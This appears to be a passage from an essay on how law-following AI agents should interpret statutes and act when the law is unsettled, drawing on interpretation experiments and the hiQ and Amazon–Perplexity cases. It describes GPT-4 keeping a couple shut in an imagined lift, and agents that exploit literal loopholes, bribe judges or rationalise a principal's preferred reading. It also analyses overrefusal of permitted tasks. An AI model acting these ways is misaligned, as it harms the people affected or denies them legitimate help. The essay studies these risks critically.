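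Agreement is therefore a poor measure of correctness. The five models are also now old, and they judged chatbot replies under a company's principles, not conduct under statutes. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman 2026) reports a newer experiment that comes closer to measuring whether models read correctly. It hid a term in real contracts and asked readers to predict what the parties had agreed. Models were right 88% of the time, practising and other experienced lawyers 59%, and lay people about half the time. Differently trained models also repeatedly gave the same answers.

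However, the models' accuracy fell to about 60% where the parties had made an unusual choice. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. If this carries over to statutes, a model that relies on what laws usually provide will do worst with unusual exemptions that somebody bargained for, like the one for dairies.

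### Ordinary meaning and formalism

Textualism seems to suit language models, since both depend on how people use words. In 2024 a federal appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and suggested that textualists consider using such tools. Pruss and Allen cite some evidence for the idea, from work in which models' judgements about what counts as a vehicle correlated with those of 2,800 English speakers in a survey.

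A model can match the public on average and still give different answers when a question is reworded. Jonathan Choi, whom Arbel and Hoffman cite among their critics, found that models' legal judgements were "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Arbel and Hoffman's consistent results are evidence against this sensitivity for contracts, but they do not show that models are stable on the meaning of a single disputed word in a statute. Instability would be a serious fault in a law-following agent, because a principal could reword an order until the agent found it legal. Textualists also want the meaning a statute's words had at enactment, and a model trained mostly on recent text may give today's meaning instead.

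Pruss and Allen argue that even a model that predicted public opinion perfectly would not settle how a rule should apply, because applying a rule involves a choice of values, and an estimate of what most people think has no democratic authority. This objection is stronger against judges who rely on such a model than against an agent that only needs a good estimate before it acts.

Other experiments tested whether models judge more formalistically than people, sticking to legal rules and ignoring other considerations. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected the model, but sympathy did not. The judges were swayed by sympathy, while law students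 behaved like the model. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, their post about the paper, reports that the model was not swayed even when explicitly told to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

The pattern held in a second experiment, about which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's April 2026 lecture, reports that human judges reached inconsistent results and made some errors, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner thinks this rigidity may be a weakness, and asked the audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

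This formalism is mostly a strength in a law-following agent, since a principal's sad story should not persuade the agent that fraud is legal. These results do not conflict with the broad readings in the earlier experiment, because a model can read a vague principle expansively and still ignore facts that the law treats as irrelevant. Formalism of this kind means following rules and precedents, which a purposivist can also do, so it does not show that models are natural textualists.

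### Which method to build in

Kieffaber argues in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* that textualists should welcome machine judges. He imagines a new country whose legislators write the laws and whose only judge is a language model, "Judge.AI". Citizens can ask it whether a planned action is legal, and the answer will bind the court later. Kieffaber claims that textualists' other aims, such as legitimacy and democracy, reduce to predictability, and that no human court could be as predictable as the machine.

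Such a service would solve much of an AI agent's problem, since the agent could ask before acting. But it would not have to be textualist, because a machine that always read statutes by their purpose, and gave the same answer before and after the event, would be just as predictable to anyone who could consult it. Kieffaber also stipulates that Judge.AI interprets words with perfect accuracy, which assumes away disputes like the one over "so" and "entitled".

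The best-known danger of reading a law literally is that an agent may obey its words but defeat its purpose. Suppose a law requires a paid break in any shift longer than six hours. An agent told to cut costs could give everyone two shifts of five hours and fifty-nine minutes, with a minute between them. A capable agent can search for such gaps far more thoroughly than a human manager. Sometimes the literal reading is also legally wrong. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory created a company that lasted six days, so that a transfer of shares would count as a tax-free "reorganization". The transaction fitted the statutory definition, but in 1935 the Supreme Court held that it was not a reorganization as Congress meant the term.

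Reading by purpose is risky too, because an agent that acts on its own idea of what a rule is for may take powers that nobody gave it. The researchers who tested the twelve methods also asked GPT-4 to run an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. Told that a deadly virus was spreading outside, the model shut a couple in the lift and was still keeping the doors closed after sixteen imagined hours, when one of them was crying. A sensible precaution is to let purpose rule out evasive readings of a prohibition, but not authorise coercion that the text does not mention.

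In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo suggests combining principles with precedents. Some developers train models to criticise their own answers against written principles, which Caputo compares to Dworkin's theory of law. Other researchers have models compare new situations with stored past decisions, which resembles the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy. When past cases support several answers, principles help choose among them.

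This is closer to what American lawyers do than pure textualism or pure purposivism. A textualist and a purposivist must both follow *Van Buren*, whichever opinion they prefer, so the choice of theory matters less as precedents accumulate. The choice matters most for new statutes and new kinds of conduct. Principles do not remove the difficulty there, because the agent still has to decide which principle should carry the most weight.

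Whatever the method, a model may give one reading without showing the others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this "ambiguity collapse". Its examples include an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books depicting "sex acts", which state law had banned. A yes or no from the model conceals that the Bible is a borderline case. The paper also objects to treating disagreement among models as noise. Reasonable people differ about what benefits humanity, so agreement among all five models might have been worse, because it would have made one reading look like the only correct one.

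The objection is stronger for broad moral principles than for law. A business that asks whether it may export a camera needs an answer, and courts exist partly to end such disagreements. But the agent can, with little extra work, record the reading it rejected along with its answer. A lawyer who reviews the decision can then see that the agent chose between readings.

### Who may choose the method

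*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists the choice of interpretive method, such as textualism or purposivism, among the decisions that designers of law-following systems must make. In some areas, however, the law itself prescribes the method. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires readers to interpret a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. An agent that ignored a treaty's purpose would therefore break the rules for interpreting it. Australia's Acts Interpretation Act likewise requires courts to prefer the reading that best achieves a statute's purpose.

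Legislatures can also define particular words. In federal statutes, "vehicle" includes any contrivance that can serve as transport on land, which covers bicycles. An agent applying such a statute should start from that definition rather than from a survey of English speakers. An agent built to use one method for all purposes will therefore get some of the law wrong, and it would be better to have it look up the rules of interpretation along with the law itself.

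The US Congress has not prescribed a general method for interpreting federal statutes, and the Supreme Court does not treat the method it uses in one case as binding in the next. Textualism now dominates, but Americans still associate it with conservative judges, so a developer who picks either textualism or purposivism takes a side in a political dispute. An agent could avoid some of this dispute by starting with the text, as nearly all American judges now do, and checking whether a purposive reading gives the same result. If it does, the agent does not need to choose between the two.

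## How an agent should act when the law is unsettled

When a statute's text and purpose conflict and no court has ruled, an AI agent still has to act or refuse. It could follow its own best reading of the law, predict what a court would decide, or defer to a designated authority. It could also ask a human or refrain from acting whenever the risk of illegality passes a threshold, but it would need one of the other methods to estimate that risk.

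### The agent's own best reading

*How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (2021), by the computer scientist John Licato, defends a version of the first rule. It argues that an AI system should act on the interpretation best supported by "minimally defeasible" arguments, those that other arguments are least able to defeat. Suppose an agent must decide whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a delivery robot. The argument that the robot is a vehicle because it has wheels and carries goods is easy to defeat, since a pushchair also has wheels and carries things. The argument that the council wanted to keep motor traffic away from children is harder to answer, so the agent should keep the robot out.

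This method works for questions that no court has considered, and it leaves arguments that a reviewer can check. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn in the Fordham article that an agent's own reasoning might lead it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and that acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. A professor who decides that income tax is unconstitutional can publish an article and keep paying the tax, but an agent that reaches the same view while running a company's payroll might stop withholding tax from thousands of employees' pay. Licato's method guards against this only if the agent treats settled practice as a strong argument in its own right.

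### Predicting a court's decision

The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting certain things. Many philosophers reject this prediction theory of law, partly because a judge cannot discover the law by predicting their own ruling. An agent can use prediction to choose an action without accepting Holmes's account of what law is.

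O'Keefe and colleagues find prediction more intuitively appealing than independent judgement because it ties the agent to a human institution, the courts. They have the authority to settle legal disputes, and most American lawyers accept the Supreme Court's statement in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) that judges have the duty "to say what the law is".

Predicting court decisions works badly where no court will ever rule. Many rules that bind the executive branch seldom reach a court in a form that judges can decide. An agent could still estimate how a court would decide such a case, but it would have few precedents to go on. This approach is therefore least reliable in parts of government, even though the case for law-following AI is strongest there.

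An agent may also be able to change the outcome it is predicting. If it can bribe a judge, hide evidence, lie under oath or talk the president into a pardon, it can correctly predict that nobody will punish it. On a literal reading of Holmes, its conduct would then be lawful.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a fix modelled on the "Erie guess", named after the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins*. Federal courts sometimes have to apply state law, for example in lawsuits between citizens of different states. If the state's own decisions do not settle a point, the federal court predicts how the state's highest court would rule. It may not base that prediction on the knowledge that the justice with the deciding vote takes bribes. The same limit would apply to an agent's predictions.

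Bribery is an easy case. It is less clear whether an agent may consider a judge's dislike of technology companies, though doing so could make its forecast more accurate. A workable test is whether a court could openly give the consideration as a reason for its decision. Under this test, the agent may consider a tradition of reading criminal statutes narrowly, but not a judge's dislike of the defendant.

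The early sketch of law-following AI went further by having the agent's adviser imagine an ideal hearing, where everyone knows the relevant facts and neither side has better lawyers. Neither side can then gain an advantage from concealment or wealth. But as the imagined court becomes less like a real one, the method comes closer to using the agent's own best reading of the law.

### Deferring to an authority

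A company could tell its agent to follow the general counsel's view on any disputed legal question, and a government department could do the same with its chief lawyer. Deferring this way gives consistent answers, makes an identifiable person responsible for them, and covers questions that courts never hear. In the American executive branch, the interpretations of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel already bind other officials.

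The danger is that the authority may work for the person giving the orders. An agent that accepts any opinion from its principal's lawyer will break the law whenever the lawyer is willing to say that an illegal act is legal. A safer version would let the authority choose only among readings that a competent lawyer could defend, and the agent would refuse to act on any others, so it would still need some legal judgement of its own to tell which readings are defensible.

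### How sure the agent must be

A simple calculation shows how the confidence an LFAI needs could vary with the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that an action is lawful, *b* the benefit if it is, and *L* the weight the agent gives to breaking the law, net of any benefit. The agent goes ahead only if

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,L, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{L}{b+L}$$

If *L* equals *b*, the agent needs to be more than 50% sure that an action is lawful. If *L* is four times *b*, it needs to be more than 80% sure, and if *L* is ninety-nine times *b*, more than 99%. *L* should reflect how serious the violation is, not the expected fine. Otherwise the agent would break the law whenever it was unlikely to get caught, as an AI henchman does.

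American tax law already grades legal confidence in a similar way. Someone who underpays tax because of a doubtful legal position usually owes the money and may also owe a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. Whether the penalty applies can depend on how strong the position was. Treasury regulations describe three standards:

| Standard | What the regulations require | Practitioners' rough figure |
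|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | A greater than 50% chance that the position will be upheld | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | Supporting authorities that are substantial in weight compared with the opposing ones | About 40% |
| Reasonable basis | A position significantly better than "not frivolous"; a merely arguable one fails | About 20% |

Only the 50% figure comes from the regulations. The other two are conventions among tax advisers, some of whom use slightly different numbers. For ordinary items, a taxpayer generally avoids the penalty for a large understatement of tax if the position has substantial authority, or if it has a reasonable basis and the taxpayer discloses it to the tax authority.

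Disclosure would be a useful condition for AI agents too. An agent could act on a weaker legal position if it told the people affected, who could then object. The percentages themselves are less suitable for agents, because a taxpayer who is wrong can pay the tax later with interest, while an agent can cause harm that cannot be undone, such as by wrongly shutting off a patient's medicine.

### An illustration: collecting a rival's prices

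Suppose a shop tells its AI agent to collect prices from a rival's public website, and the rival has sent a letter forbidding it. The agent does not know which court would hear a lawsuit. This matters because American federal appeals courts cover different regions, and one court's rulings do not bind the others. The agent estimates a 60% chance of a court in which the collection is 90% likely to be lawful, and a 40% chance of one in which it is 40% likely to be lawful. Overall, the chance that it is lawful is

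$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.70$$

The four rules lead to different decisions.

| Rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Own best reading | Collects the prices if it finds the arguments for legality stronger, and otherwise refuses, even if most courts would disagree |
| Prediction | Collects the prices, because a court would probably find this lawful |
| Deference | Does what the shop's lawyer advises, and has no answer if the lawyer has not considered the question |
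| Threshold of 20% risk | Asks a human or holds back, because the risk is 30% |

The 70% figure depends heavily on where the lawsuit takes place. If the shop could arrange for the friendlier court to hear any dispute, the figure would rise to 90% with no change in the agent's conduct. Choosing a court is often legal, so a ban on counting bribes and hidden evidence would not exclude it. But if the agent relied on it, its estimate would reflect its principal's tactics as well as the law.

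Suppose that agents carry out 10,000 such tasks. If each raised a separate legal question with a 70% chance of a favourable answer, about 3,000 would be unlawful, almost always between 2,850 and 3,150. But if all of them depend on the same question and one court settles it, there is a 70% chance that none is unlawful and a 30% chance that all 10,000 are. The average is still 3,000, but a threshold that seems sensible for a single task may be reckless for a policy that covers all of them. Seeking an answer in advance also becomes much more worthwhile, since one ruling covers every task.

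### What the courts have said

hiQ Labs, a data analytics company, sought such a ruling. It collected public profiles from LinkedIn, which sent it a letter ordering it to stop. hiQ then asked a court to declare that LinkedIn could not invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking statute at issue in *Van Buren*. In the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states let hiQ keep collecting profiles while the case continued. It found only a "serious question" about whether access can be "without authorization" on a site that is open to everyone but has turned one visitor away.

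Later summaries make the ruling sound firmer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the court as holding that scraping public data is not access without authorization. An agent that read only the summary would be too confident. According to the alert, the case ended after the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban. The shop's agent therefore needs to check the rival's terms of use as well as the anti-hacking statute.

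Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity concerns an agent, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a trial judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Act and barred its agents from Amazon's systems. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person. It held that the user accessed the site, because the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers did not. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left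 the ruling in place.

An agent that relied on the trial judge's order in April would have predicted that Perplexity's conduct was illegal, and by mid-August it would have predicted the opposite on the same facts. This reversal is a reason to have low confidence in such predictions more than a reason to stop making them. The appeals court acknowledged that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

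The ruling gives the shop less protection than it seems to. The court decided who accessed Amazon's site but did not decide whether Amazon's objection made the access unauthorised. In the illustration, the shop is the user, so it would probably count as accessing the rival's site, and the effect of the letter would remain open. The court also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as accessing the site itself. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that agents increasingly run on their developers' servers, which makes the location of the software a poor long-term test. Wu would instead ask whose task the agent is carrying out. An agent carrying out its user's task would have the user's permissions, unless the developer used the session for its own purposes.

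The court's description of the assistant as a tool could also mislead a law-following agent. If "whoever" excludes AI agents, an agent that reads the Act very literally could conclude that it can never violate it. To avoid this, developers would have to make the agent check whether a person would break the law by doing the same thing, or whether its principal would break the law by ordering it.

### Good faith and rationalisation

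O'Keefe and colleagues say that someone must be able to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable reading of the law or merely rationalising. An agent trained to satisfy its principal may settle on the convenient reading and then find arguments for it.

To check whether the shop's agent reads the law in its principal's favor, a tester could tell a copy of the agent that its principal owns the website and wants to stop the collection. If the copy finds the collection illegal, the agent's reading depends on which side it represents. The agent could also send the legal question to a separate model that does not know which answer the principal wants. This works only if the agent passes on all the facts, including the letter, so a reviewer needs a record of what the agent sent.

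Explanations help somewhat. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues describe "argument graphs", which set out in symbols how each argument supports or undermines a legal conclusion. Researchers have used them to analyse trade secret law and the ownership of wild animals. A reviewer can check each step in a graph, but a one-sided argument can be valid at every step and still omit the strongest objection.

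Tax law largely avoids the question of sincerity. Under the Treasury regulations, whether a position has substantial authority depends only on the strength of the authorities, not on what the taxpayer believes or the chance that the return will escape an audit. Regulators could judge an agent's legal reading by the same kind of test, without having to discover what the agent "really" believed.

### The costs of caution

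A cautious developer could set the threshold for refusal very low and have agents refuse anything legally doubtful. The workshop proceedings call the refusal of acceptable requests "overrefusal", which makes a system less useful without making anyone safer. It can also be dangerous. For example, an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target may endanger the soldiers who depend on it. An agent could avoid some wrong refusals by asking a human each time, but it would lose much of its value if it consulted a lawyer about every legal question.

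Strict obedience can also change what a law does. Scholars use the term "perfect enforcement" for a system that catches or prevents every violation, and people often resent it even for laws they support, such as speed limits. Legislators may have written a rule on the assumption that officials would rarely enforce it. For example, a town might have an old bylaw, ignored by the police for decades, that requires a permit for every raffle. If every school's AI agent refused to organise a raffle without a permit, the bylaw would start to restrict raffles. If the agents also refused whenever the bylaw *might* apply, they would enforce it more strictly than any court would.

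O'Keefe and colleagues note in the Fordham article that legal systems also need some disobedience to develop. If agents treated every threatening letter as settling the matter, fewer disputes would reach the courts, and website owners could ban lawful activity just by objecting to it. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects that website operators "will overclaim any legally backed prerogative they have".

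If an agent refuses a task, its principal can still do it in person or ask a court for a declaration, as hiQ did. But lawsuits are expensive, and few people would bring one over a raffle. It makes more sense to let agents act on reasonable but contested readings of the law when any harm would be small and reversible, and to require much greater confidence before they detain someone or cut off a benefit.

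### Who controls the reading

Each rule gives somebody power over a large number of agents. Deference gives it to the designated authority. In the executive branch that is ultimately the president, who can issue interpretations of law that bind other officials. If government agents had to accept those interpretations, a president could make all of them treat an illegal programme as lawful at once. If Congress required the agents to reject some interpretations, it might intrude on the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open.

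If agents act on predictions of how courts will rule, judges gain power over what those agents do. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change how every LFAI reads a law, which would spread that judge's mistakes and expose the judge to pressure from anyone with an interest in the result. They propose that a panel of trial judges, randomly chosen from around the country, hear such disputes first. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases. A panel would dilute one judge's unusual views, but its ruling would still affect every agent at once, whereas human officials react to a doubtful ruling unevenly, which gives appeals courts time to correct it.

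An agent that follows its own best reading of unsettled law gives its developer power over how that law is applied, because the developer's training shapes which arguments the agent finds convincing. AI companies already tell their agents to obey the law, and they publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) directly shapes how Claude models behave and is the final authority on what Anthropic wants them to be. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A company with that goal has more reason to prefer cautious readings where it could be sued than where somebody else would bear the loss.

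Developers can't list every doubtful case, so they have to leave some to the model's judgement. The more they leave to it, the harder it is for outsiders to tell how the model will read a contested statute. Critics writing in Lawfare make a related complaint, that Anthropic's document borrows the symbolic authority of public law for a corporate product and downplays who holds the power to shape the model. Developers could make their models' interpretations clearer by publishing how their agents read the most contested laws, so that lawyers and the public could challenge those readings before millions of agents act on them.
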